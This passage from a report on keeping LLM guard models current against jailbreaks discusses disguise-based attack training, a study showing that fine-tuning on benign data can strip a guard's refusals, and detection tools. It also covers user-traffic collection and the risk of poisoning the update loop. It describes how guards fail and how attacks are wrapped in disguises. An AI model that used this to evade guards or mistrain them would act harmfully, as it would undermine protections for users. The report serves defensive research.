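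The team also tested whether the attacks need to change during training. With the same number of examples, a guard trained on attacks prepared in advance averaged 89.6% on the nine benchmarks. Choosing the attacks during training from a fixed pool of 200 disguises raised this to 92.5%, and also letting the pool grow raised it to 95.0%.

Training on the disguised harmless prompts prevented many false alarms. DARWIN-Guard let through 98.8% of prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, compared with 81.5% for a version trained without them and 58.2% for one trained without any harmless prompts. PIQA is an easy test for a guard, though. DARWIN-Guard flagged 20% of the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which are close to forbidden subjects.

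DARWIN can find new disguises but not new harmful subjects, because it takes every label from a prompt that was already labeled. Three of the six published updates to Sangfor's guard were needed to cover new subjects.

### How retraining can damage a guard

Retraining can also remove abilities the guard already had. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of benign instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that signal a refusal. The table shows how many prompts each guard refused. The last column is for guards fine-tuned with a protective method, explained below.

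| Guard | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| WildGuard 7B | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The paper reports that fine-tuning degraded all three guards, but Llama Guard's refusals rose. The search used to identify refusals and compliance is also poorly suited to Llama Guard, a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe". Even before fine-tuning, 18 of Llama Guard's 20 outputs counted as neither.

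After fine-tuning, none of Granite Guardian's outputs could be classified, and the measured distance between its internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. This may mean that the model had stopped working altogether, not just lost the ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

A larger test of WildGuard used four public benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 3.6% with protection.

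The protective method works during fine-tuning, so it prevents damage and doesn't repair a guard afterwards. It first uses 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeated, to find the directions in the guard's activations that best separate the two groups. It then adds a penalty for moving along those directions:

L = task loss + λ × average of Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, U picks out the separating directions, F gives more weight to those with stronger activations, and the sum runs over several layers. The method raises λ when the new task conflicts with the penalty.

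Hossain and colleagues' method largely preserved Granite Guardian's refusals. The two tests gave conflicting results for WildGuard, which refused fewer prompts than the original guard but had a lower attack success rate. Hossain and colleagues compare their method only with unprotected fine-tuning, although mixing some of the guard's old labelled data into the new set is simpler and might have worked as well.

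The experiment is a reason for developers to test a guard after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data. It doesn't show that ordinary updates cause such damage, because Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions, whereas a normal update gives a guard more labelled examples of its usual task.

### What user traffic adds and what it costs

User traffic can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the instructions for generating synthetic data. Bank customers, for example, alerted Sangfor to gambling requests that its guard had let through. Traffic also contains the ordinary messages that a guard wrongly flags, in the proportions that determine how often it raises false alarms in use.

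Collecting evidence takes time, however. If attackers use a new method five times a day and the system notices every use, collecting 30 examples takes six days. Cutting the update from 90 hours to 16 then reduces the total delay by roughly a third, from about 9.8 days to 6.7. For a rarer attack, faster retraining would save a smaller share of the total. Sangfor's staff can shorten the wait by collecting disguises from papers and forums before attackers use them against many customers.

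Some failures also go unnoticed, because a successful attacker has no reason to report one. Piet and colleagues tested software that looks for these failures. It picks out prompts that produced a harmful answer, separates the harmful request from the text that disguises it, and tries that text with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the software reports a jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. This was worse than a regularly retrained detector, but the software caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed.

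Updating a guard model in use requires someone to store and read users' messages. Piet and colleagues built their dataset from public sources because privacy restrictions kept them from testing on chatbot companies' traffic. Sangfor's published test sets come largely from its customers' traffic, and Ming and colleagues don't describe how they removed personal details.

### Updates with and without human review

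Piet and colleagues made the most direct comparison between machine and human labels. They retrained two versions of their detector every week, one on human labels and the other on its own predictions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for a detector trained only on the first month of data.

Training the detector on its own labels worked because it already classified nearly everything correctly and new jailbreaks resembled old ones. The same approach would have failed on Sangfor's gambling threat, because the original guard caught only 42.6% of the harmful messages in that test. It would have labelled the other 57% harmless, and training on those labels would have reinforced the mistake. Piet and colleagues expect their method to fail on completely new kinds of attack.

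Sangfor's comparison of SESG with its manual process doesn't isolate the effect of human review either. SESG matched or exceeded the manual process's F1 scores in less time, but people had confirmed every threat before SESG started. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the same update loop with and without people checking the generated examples.

Ming and colleagues say they keep the human confirmation because it makes the loop harder to poison. Without it, an attacker could send many messages designed to mistrain the guard. They don't test this claim. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector.
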